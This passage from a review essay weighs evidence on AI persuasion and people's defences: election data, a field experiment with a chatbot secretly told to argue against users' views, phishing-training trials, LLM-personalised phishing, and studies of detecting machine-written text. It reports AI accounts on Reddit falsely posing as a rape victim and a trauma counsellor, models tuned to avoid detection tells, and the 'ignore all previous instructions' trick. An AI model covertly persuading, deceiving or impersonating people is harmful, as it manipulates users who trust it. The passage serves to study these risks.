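Tadepalli's main evidence is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own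 posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Volunteers give the persuader their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

The election results are weaker evidence than they seem. They involve AI-generated advertisements, whereas the large effects in experiments come from conversation. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more effective than single, static messages. Polls can also miss by four points for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Such data could not reveal an effect of a few tenths of a point, let alone the 0.05 points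 in Chen and colleagues' calculation. OpenAI could report only on the influence operations it caught. The evidence shows that AI persuasion has not transformed politics so far, but it may have had small or well-hidden effects.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that real-world ability is surprisingly hard to measure. The article describes one case where AI persuasion did seem to work outside the laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some falsely claimed to be, for example, a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. But the forum's members had come to have their opinions challenged, so the accounts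 never had to win anyone's attention. Linch still gives the experiments less weight than the fact that little AI persuasion has been seen in the world, and guesses that AI's overall ability is between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's.

Velez and colleagues ran a more direct test, with a control group and conditions closer to normal use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. They picked this policy because few people have firm opinions about it and because conversations about jobs and money would give the chatbot many chances to raise it.

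The chatbot had few chances to raise the policy, and did so in about 3.4% of conversations over the eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the stealth group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested economic topics to the app. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the policy. Stealth persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069), while a single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, shifted it by 0.36. The open conversation raised support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the stealth campaign, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

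Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. The secret instruction raised the share of users who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. Poor reach thus accounts for a factor of about two, and weaker persuasion must account for the remaining factor of about five. The stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words in sentences about the policy, compared with 212 in the open one, and some users had heard those words weeks before the final survey.

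The researchers could have made the chatbot push harder, but users had to want to keep talking to it. As it was, the stealth group rated it slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less inclined to keep using it. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Users' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion seems to work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject at length.

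The experiment tested one policy and one fairly cautious instruction, and the users knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues also note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Still, the experiment is the best evidence that ordinary inattention protects people, and it suggests that people who bring up the subject themselves are the least protected.

### Why repeated messages fade

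Unlike refusing a conversation, which takes at least a quick decision, habituation to repeated messages happens without one. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains how this works with the warnings that computers show before a risky download or installation. A user forms a mental model of a warning when she first sees it. She unconsciously compares later warnings with the model and pays less attention to similar ones, an effect psychologists call response decrement. If she sees no warnings for a while, the model fades and some of her attention comes back, which is known as recovery. A warning that looks new also gets her attention again, because it doesn't match the model.

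Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that this drop in attention is large. In one cited by Vance and colleagues, users saw a message box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its content changed. In another, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those said they did so because they saw warnings every day. But in most of this research, people saw far more warnings in one sitting than they would in normal life, and researchers can't measure how much attention recovers overnight from a single sitting.

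Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments. In the first, participants viewed warnings each day for a five-day working week while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. People who have habituated to an image show less activity in some brain regions when they see it again, and their eyes explore it less. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, recovering partly between days but not enough to offset the decline. Participants habituated much less to warnings that changed appearance from one showing to the next, by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in.

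The second experiment measured whether people heeded warnings, which brain activity and eye movements show only indirectly. For three weeks, people installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Their adherence to the warnings fell substantially with the fixed design, but it fell much more slowly with the changing design and was still high at the end.

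People learn to ignore repeated messages whether or not the messages deserve attention. This happens both to someone who no longer notices the sales emails in her inbox and to someone who clicks through every security warning. Varying the messages should restore attention in both cases, and language models make that very easy. A persuader can have each message written afresh, so that no recipient sees the same one twice, while the notice that labels a message as AI-generated or suspicious usually looks the same every time. People could then start ignoring the label sooner than the messages it is supposed to flag.

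That inference comes from experiments on how warnings look, and it may not fully apply to how messages are worded. People might habituate to a whole category, such as fundraising texts, even if each one is worded differently. Warning designers can also vary their warnings.

Repeated persuasion doesn't always lead to indifference. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks, and collected 1,416 observations. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the content and produced more reactance, the resentment people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom to choose. They did not produce message fatigue or change attitudes. Most reactions showed no trend over time, but anger grew steadily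 with exposure.

Two weeks is a short time, and people who already agree that texting while driving is dangerous may have had little room to change their attitudes. But the result suggests that a persuader who keeps repeating a message may annoy people before boring them. Annoyance gives people some defence against a chatbot that nags, but it doesn't separate good advice from bad any better than habituation does, since the advice that angered these participants was sound.

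### Why rare attacks get through

Someone who does look at every message can still miss the dangerous one if she hardly ever meets one. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare. Researchers have demonstrated it with email, using a simulated clerical job in which participants dealt with 300 messages containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, which works out at 3, 15 or 60 attacks. At 1%, an attack was significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of how common attacks were, so each halving of their frequency cost about the same amount of accuracy. (Three attacks per person is a small number, so the 1% group shows the pattern across participants much better than it shows how good any one of them was.)

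Signal detection theory offers a partial explanation. A reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag a message only if it is more likely to be an attack than not. When attacks are rare, an email has to look very suspicious to pass that test. If p is the share of attacks, the cut-off that minimises mistakes is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

The table applies this to a hypothetical reader with a d′ of 2, which is fairly good discernment.

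| Share of messages that are attacks | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off (c) | 2.30 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Attacks caught | 10% | 32% | 62% | 84% |
| Honest messages flagged | 0.05% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 16% |

The reader's discernment is the same in every column, yet she catches 62% of attacks when they are common and only 10% when they are very rare. Real readers have good reason to be more careful than this, because falling for an attack usually does much more harm than checking an honest email. This arithmetic also doesn't fully explain the prevalence effect, since people do worse on rare targets even after researchers allow for how rare they are.

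A better spam filter can therefore leave people worse at catching the attacks that remain. In a batch of 300 emails with 60 attacks, the hypothetical reader would miss about 23. If the filter improved until only 3 attacks remained per batch, she would miss between two and three of them, so she would add little protection beyond the filter's. The filter is still well worth having, but it cuts successful attacks by only 88%, even though it cuts attacks by 95%. In practice, the attacks that get past a filter are probably also the ones that most resemble honest mail, which would lower her d′ as well. An attacker who understood this could keep attacks rare. The simulated phishing emails that many employers send as training have the opposite effect, because they make attacks seem more common.

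If machine persuasion becomes common, the prevalence effect predicts that people will catch a larger share of it, mostly by lowering their cut-off for flagging a message. In the table, as attacks rise from 1% to 20% of messages, the share of attacks caught rises about sixfold, but the share of honest messages flagged rises about ninetyfold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 22.

Even that adjustment requires people to know that machine persuasion has become common. People usually discover a scam when their money disappears, and a colleague can warn the whole office about a phishing email. A chatbot that slants its advice leaves less evidence. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with book buyers, fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot noticed any bias. Readers set their cut-off by how often they think they encounter persuasion, so if most of it goes unnoticed, they will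 keep treating it as rare.

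## What phishing trials show about training and experience

If people adapt well to any form of persuasion, they should adapt well to phishing, in which an email poses as a message from a trusted sender. Email fraud has been around for decades, most people with an inbox have seen plenty of it, and mistakes can be expensive. People also have a better chance of learning to resist it than slanted advice from a chatbot, because they more often find out that they were fooled. Phishing works when the reader clicks a link or types in a password, and a server can record both. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, which lets researchers test people during their ordinary work.

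### How much of the credit belongs to spam filters

Bulk email is older than the web. In 1978, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to several hundred users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and many complained. Thirty years later, spam made up most of the world's email. Much of it came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers.

In 2008, computer scientists measured how often spam worked. They infiltrated a botnet called Storm and changed the links in part of its spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised website. Over 26 days, this part of the botnet tried to send almost 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails resulted in 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails.

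Readers account for only part of that figure. About three quarters of the emails never reached a mail server that would accept them. Filters then caught most of the rest, at least at the big providers. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than one pharmacy email in 10,000 reached a Gmail or Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A university department's commercial filter let through 0.131%.

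The researchers could not tell how many emails reached inboxes overall, and any estimate of the readers' skill depends on that number. If everyone had been behind a filter like the university's, about 455,000 emails would have arrived, and the 10,522 visits would mean readers clicked on 2.3% of them. If a tenth of all the emails had arrived, readers would have clicked on only 0.03%. Recipients in the United States responded least and those in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria most, but these differences could reflect what people had learned or how good their filters were.

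Only 0.3% of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy anything. But when Storm's emails offered an electronic postcard instead, about 8% of visitors downloaded and ran a program that, in the criminals' version, would have infected their computers. The researchers estimated that even with so few buyers, the whole botnet's pharmacy emails could bring in around $7,000 a day in sales. Spam costs almost nothing to send, so it can be worth sending even when nearly everyone ignores it.

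### A trial with an untrained control group

Some phishing gets past every filter, so employers try to train staff to recognize it. The usual method is embedded training, in which staff who click a link in a simulated phishing email land on a page that tells them about the mistake and explains what they should have noticed. The page gives them feedback, meaning reliable information after a decision about whether the message was right. This feedback arrives within seconds, while people who accept a misleading argument rarely get any that quickly.

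*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of phishing training among 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. When employees clicked a link in a simulated phishing email, the fifth in the control group saw only an error page. The others saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Both came in generic versions and versions tailored to the email.

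Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. The emails used ten lures, or pretexts for getting the reader to click. Employees received the lures in different orders so that the researchers could separate the effect of the training from the effect of each lure. The table shows the share of staff who clicked, with the four training groups averaged together.

| Lure | Untrained | Trained |
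|---|---|---|
| Outlook account suspended | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared work document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document on Docusign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

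On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than among untrained staff. After the researchers adjusted for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the training groups (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). Training helped, but the lure mattered far more. Among untrained staff, the failure rate was more than 25 percentage points higher for the vacation policy lure than for the account lures.

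The 1.7-point effect somewhat understates how much a training page helps the people who see it. Only people who clicked got the training, and a typical email caught about a tenth of staff, so many people in the training groups had not yet seen a page when the next lure arrived. If roughly a third of everyone in those groups had seen one, which is a guess, the effect on them would be about five points. That would be useful, but most people who would fall for the vacation policy email without training would still fall for it with training.

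Few employees paid much attention to the training page. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of all sessions, depending on the format. They formally completed only 24% of sessions. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, because employees completed their first session about as rarely as later ones.

The medical centre also required staff to take a longer security course every year, which they could not just close. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. Those who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so it may have given everyone a small lasting benefit, but the researchers found no sign of a benefit that fades over the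 year.

Interactive training gave the most encouraging result. People who completed at least one interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who were given interactive training but never finished a session. The training may have taught them something, or people who finish training may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues see some evidence that the training itself helped, because people who finished a static training page did no better than those who didn't, and carefulness should have helped them too.

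That argument is reasonable but not decisive. To finish a static page, an employee only had to reach the bottom and click a button, whereas the interactive exercise required an answer to every question. The people who finished the exercise may therefore have been more conscientious to begin with than those who finished the page. A trial could test this by giving a random half of staff protected time to complete the exercise, then comparing everyone in the two halves, whether or not they finished it.

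By the end of the eight months, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first email. This is consistent with widespread susceptibility. An average of 12.7% of recipients clicked on each email, so if everyone had been equally likely to click, about two thirds would have done so at least once in eight emails. A few people did click unusually often. Some 3.5% clicked on four or more emails, compared with the roughly 1% that equal susceptibility would predict. But an employer who retrained or disciplined only those people would miss most of the employees who clicked, including hundreds who first clicked on the eighth email.

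### Why trials of training disagree

An earlier trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails, and half were shown a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the half who saw no page, and they submitted passwords or took some other dangerous action 27% more often. Across both halves, 32% of employees clicked at least once.

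One possible reason is false reassurance. Of the employees who answered a questionnaire and remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have drawn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback by thinking that the page had intercepted a real attack.

A short warning on top of suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who saw one clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw none, and adding the reasons for suspicion made no significant difference. The warning appears at the moment of decision, so it doesn't rely on memory. But software has to spot the suspicious email first, and people who see too many warnings may get used to them.

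The same research group later tried to find out which part of training is effective. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who typed in their password got the usual training page. Others got no training but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed again. The control group got no feedback. The table covers only employees who failed a test early enough to be tested again.

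| After a failed test | Employees | Gave a password on two emails | Gave a password on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email and the training page both reduced repeat failures, and the difference between them was not significant. The warning email did better on a milder measure, clicking the link. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing through inattention more than ignorance, and that training helps mainly by reminding them that phishing exists. Even the most susceptible employees they interviewed said they learned nothing new from the training page.

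The 7.9% in the last column is only ten people, and the 0.7% is one. The warning email also combined a threat with a reminder, and the trial can't separate their effects. But the conclusion fits the San Diego results, where most people only glanced at the page. It also resembles Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy customers became more suspicious of a salesperson once something reminded them of persuasive motives.

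The effect of training reminders fades over time. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored better on security quizzes just after training but returned to their original scores within four or five months. In one study, the gain was gone after a month. Quiz scores are an imperfect measure of whether people will click on phishing links. Employers can keep sending reminders, but protection then depends on those reminders and does not build up as knowledge would.

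Many other studies report gains larger than 1.7 points. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of simulated emails that fooled staff fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. But a fall over time can mislead, because some lures fool far more people than others. If the San Diego medical centre had sent everyone the vacation policy email in January and the suspended Outlook account email in December, failures would have dropped from about 31% to 2% without anyone learning anything. The 2025 study used randomly allocated groups and a month-by-month model to reduce this confounding, but reports that they did not remove it entirely.

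Comparing trained employees with an untrained group that receives the same emails in the same months helps isolate the effect of training, because easier lures, better filters and news stories about scams affect both groups alike. Laboratory studies can correctly show that training works on people who pay attention and still overestimate its effect at work, because volunteers may spend 15 minutes on material that an employee closes in seven seconds.

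Some trials with control groups still find that training helps. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier field experiment with 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Some learned rules for spotting phishing, some received mindfulness training, which encourages people to stop and think before they act on a message, and a control group received no training. In a simulated attack ten days later, the mindfulness group did better than the other two. This suggests that a habit of pausing may help more than learning rules, although ten days is too short to show whether the habit lasts.

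Experience on the job may also help protect employees from phishing. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, new employees were less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about 25% of successful attacks. At those proportions, a newcomer was about three times as likely to fall for an email as a colleague. New staff may be worse at recognising phishing, but they also don't yet know what their employer's genuine emails look like. An experienced employee can spot an odd message because she knows how the personnel department writes, which a general course on phishing couldn't teach her.

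### What happens when the lure changes

The two account lures in San Diego caught fewer than 2% of staff overall, while the dress code and vacation policy lures caught more than a quarter. People may have learned from experience to recognize "Your account has a problem", which is one of the oldest pretexts in phishing and the subject of many warnings. But staff presumably also care more about their holidays than about another login notice, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

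*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated phishing emails sent to 7,741 employees of a German university. Of those who received a standard password-reset lure, 4.1% clicked. Similar lures had caught 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff in two exercises in 2024. Employees may have learned to recognize the template, though the researchers note that more people may have been on holiday or have stopped using their accounts.

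The experiment mainly tested how people responded to emails written for them individually. Some employees received a generic email, and others received a personalised one written by either a language model or a researcher.

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person or a model | 3.9% |
| Personalised by a language model | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand (99 recipients) | 24.2% |

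Generic emails worked almost equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. Personalisation mattered, and the personalised email written by a person worked best, although with 24 clicks from 99 people the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 34%. One in ten people clicked on the model's personalised emails, even though the university had told everyone a week before the emails began that an exercise was coming and had sent them training material.

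Among employees with some public information online, the model's personalisation raised clicking by a factor of about 1.7, less than the nearly threefold increase over generic emails that Czybik and colleagues describe. Their figure compares groups that were not quite alike, because only employees with public information could receive a personalised email, and most of the generic ones went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Just under 6% of them clicked on average, with rates from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and the amount of information, and the factor of 1.7 uses this group as its baseline. Employees with the most public information seemed hardly affected by personalisation, with 6.3% clicking on the personalised emails and between 5% and 6% on the generic ones.

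A smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), found far higher rates among 101 people in and around universities. Only 12% of those sent a generic scam email clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for personalised emails written by a model, and 56% when a person checked the model's work.

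The participants in Heiding and colleagues' study had good reason to click. They had signed up in return for a $5 gift card or donation, had told the researchers what they worked on, and had heard that they would receive targeted marketing emails based on it. An email about their field from an unfamiliar sender was roughly what they expected, whereas the German employees expected an attack. Each group had only about 25 members, so 12% means three people and 54% about thirteen or fourteen. The study is decent evidence that tailored emails fool more people than generic ones do, but poor evidence of how many they would fool at work. Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so neither sets an upper limit on how many people such emails could fool.

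Participants' explanations help to show why personalisation works. In both groups that received the model's emails, about 40% of those who answered said that the personal details had made them trust the message, while nobody in the generic group said so. Trusting personal details used to be a sensible rule of thumb, because strangers rarely looked up someone's research before writing to them. Language models have made this easy, so personal details are now much weaker evidence of a sender's good faith. People who learned the rule over many years have to unlearn it, and a training page about misspelled words and urgent demands won't help them.

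Personalisation may also weaken the protection colleagues give each other. In their 15-month study, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Around 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. At that speed, a few alert people can protect a whole company, because the IT department can delete the email from everyone else's inbox. This is easiest when everyone receives the same email. If each person gets a different one, the department has to find something else the emails share, such as the sender's address.

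### How far the results apply to persuasion

Clicking on a phishing link is clearly a mistake, so a training page can correct it. Questions of opinion often have no right answer to put on such a page. Someone who changes their mind about housing policy after talking to a chatbot may have been misled, or may have heard a good argument for the first time. Even if each factual claim in the conversation is either true or false, nobody tells the person which at the end. Employees in these trials improved only slightly despite prompt, reliable feedback, so people who get little or no feedback will probably learn more slowly.

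Machine persuasion may be easier to resist than phishing in some ways. Many people fall for phishing because they are hurrying through an inbox, whereas a persuasive conversation lasts for minutes and gives them time to think. They also pay little attention to training pages because they care little about them, and they may care more about being misled on politics or money. But people in the debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had that time to think and still barely noticed false claims.

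Reminders should carry over from phishing to machine persuasion better than lessons do. Orchinik and Rand's short warning, which roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot, worked much like the reminder emails in the Swiss company. But suspicion is easier to act on with phishing. An employee who suspects an email can check the sender's address or call the colleague who supposedly wrote it, and if she still can't decide, she can delete it and lose little. A suspicious voter has no equally quick way to check thirty claims about rent control.

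Even the successful phishing trials are weak evidence of discernment, because most don't measure how people treated honest emails. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails were right 68% of the time on average. That figure doesn't show whether training made employees more accurate, and we can't calculate their d′ without knowing how many honest emails they left alone.

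Employers can also use protections that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Ho and colleagues suggest that money for training might be better spent on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, or on physical security keys that people need in addition to their password. Either may keep an attacker out of an employee's account even if she completely believes a phishing email. Voters have no similar safeguard against acting on a misleading argument they believe.

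## Whether people can tell machine-written text

A voter who can't check thirty claims about rent control could still know to be careful with them if she could tell that a machine wrote them. In most studies, though, people do little better than chance at recognising machine-written text. A few readers are very good at it, seemingly because they use different cues.

### What bad writing used to give away

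Clumsy writing used to expose a lot of email fraud. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of who falls for phishing, lists misspellings and grammatical errors among the features that make readers suspicious. *The psychological interaction of spam email features* (2019) examined how people combine such signs, including awkward prose, odd structure and an implausible premise. People classified emails most accurately when two features agreed, such as bad writing and an unlikely story, or good writing and a likely one. When one feature was abnormal, people usually judged the other more accurately, and they needed less evidence to call it abnormal too.

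Language models remove the awkward prose and odd structure from fraudulent messages. They can't easily remove the implausible premise, because a fraudster still has to explain why a stranger is offering the reader money. But if the spam results carry over, fluent writing weakens even this warning sign, because a reader who sees nothing wrong with the prose will need more evidence before she doubts the story.

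### Cues that pointed the wrong way

Readers who suspect a machine need different cues, and the ones they first used were poor. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants, who read short profiles of Airbnb hosts, online daters and freelancers. Some profiles were real, and the others came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained further on thousands of real profiles. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

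The people judging the profiles agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, so they weren't guessing at random. They seem to have shared rules that didn't work. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a profile with the features that actually marked machine text.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that people suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
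| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear difference |
| Family words | −9% | No clear difference |

Repetition and nonsense were good cues, but people gave them too little weight. Grammatical problems, long words, rare word pairs and contractions misled people. First-person pronouns and mentions of family made a profile seem human but were about equally common in human-written and machine-written profiles. A simple classifier that used only other people's ratings of nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time, so by relying on bad cues, readers lost most of the small advantage they could have had.

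A sender can exploit a cue that carries no information as easily as one that misleads. Readers trust a profile that mentions a daughter, and a machine can easily mention one. To test this, Jakesch and colleagues generated many profiles, trained classifiers on the earlier participants' judgements, and selected profiles from the fifth that the classifiers rated most human-sounding. One selected freelancer profile introduced its imaginary author as a mother of three and grandmother of two. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written, even though the language model had not improved.

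### Readers who do notice

Those models are long obsolete, and participants spent a median of only 14 seconds on each profile. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used longer texts. They paid nine people about $2 per text to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words and explain each verdict in a paragraph. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title.

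Five of the nine participants often used language models for writing or editing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. This gives a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about 0.15, so they told the two apart extremely well, with little bias toward either answer. The other four used language models only for other purposes or not at all. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.13. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale.

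The five experts then judged four more batches of 60, without learning which of their answers were wrong. The averages below are of their individual scores, and the majority column shows how many AI articles at least three of the five correctly identified.

| Source of the AI articles | Average caught | Weakest expert | Majority vote | Human articles wrongly flagged (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
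| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 97% | 3% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known tells | 74% | 0% | 100% | 7% |

Paraphrasing made no difference. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, then instructed o1-pro to avoid those clues. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the articles, probably because they relied on many clues. In their explanations, they most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by sentence structure, such as constant lists of three. They also noticed quotations that sounded just like the article around them. The non-experts suspected any fancy word or neutral tone.

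The exception was an expert whose detection rate fell from 93% on the paraphrased articles to 17% on o1-pro's and then to zero. O1-pro often used contractions and colloquial phrases, which this expert took as signs of a human author. The expert's explanations for the two batches before o1-pro had not mentioned formality. Contractions had misled Jakesch and colleagues' participants in the same way.

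The researchers found one excellent reader in their first group and recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so these five people can't show how common the skill is. All four recruits did well on the first batch, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, people skimming a social media feed don't read the way paid annotators do.

People who know a subject well can still fail to recognise machine-written text about it if they don't know how models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes studies in which running coaches often couldn't identify AI-generated training plans and spine surgeons couldn't identify AI-written personal statements. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

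### Asking questions in a live conversation

In a conversation, a suspicious person can ask questions. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), 284 participants took part in five-minute text chats. An interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 36% of the time when it had only a brief instruction to convince them that it was human, and 73% of the time when it also had a detailed persona.

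The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually wrote fewer than five words, left out apostrophes and never ended a sentence with a full stop. Giving the same model a page of extra instructions cut interrogators' accuracy from 64% to 27%. That is well below chance, which means the cues they relied on were now leading them to mistake the real human for the machine.

Most interrogators made small talk, and asking about the weather was one of the least useful approaches. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how their partner reacted, or tried a known trick such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. People could learn to ask better questions, but a developer who knew those questions could prepare the model for them.

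Those interrogators knew that one partner was a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into three-member groups that wrote stories, debated ethical dilemmas or ranked survival items. Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each teammate was human. They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.117, with a confidence interval that just includes zero, the value expected from guessing.

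As defined above, c was about 0.54, so people needed a lot of evidence before they called anyone a machine. Counting "not sure" as a failure to flag raises c, but it is still about 0.38 without those answers. Yan and colleagues describe the lean towards "human" as slight, but they measure it with β. Because β equals e^(c × d′), it stays near 1 whenever d′ is near zero, however strongly people lean.

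A computer model used cues in the conversations to classify teammates as human or AI very accurately. People instead suspected teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, which had little to do with who was human. They trusted supportive AI teammates about as much as human ones (5.6 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale) and argumentative AI teammates less (4.9).

Yan and colleagues conclude that there was no skilled minority among their participants, because individual scores clustered around zero. But each participant judged only two teammates, which is far too few to identify a skilled individual, so the data can't rule out people like Russell and colleagues' experts.

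Longer conversations may not make machine-written text much easier to spot either. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people compare real and AI-generated group discussions and found no significant overall effect of length.

### Whether learned tells last

The clearest evidence that readers' cues go out of date comes from *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and one by an AI. Each participant chose once, with some asked to pick the AI's answer and others the person's.

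| Task | d′ for GPT-4 | d′ for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

These values come from choices between two texts and would be about 30% lower on the scale used for single texts. People were right roughly three times in four at the highest value and a little more than half the time at the lowest. The criterion in this design measures only a preference for the first or second answer, so it doesn't measure skepticism.

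GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers had learned to treat length as a sign of AI. By the second test this sign had stopped working, because GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's. They had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but many readers still relied on length and made little use of the new signs. This is lag in the sense defined at the start. The texts had also become harder to tell apart, though a statistical model using 12 simple features still identified GPT-5's answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's.

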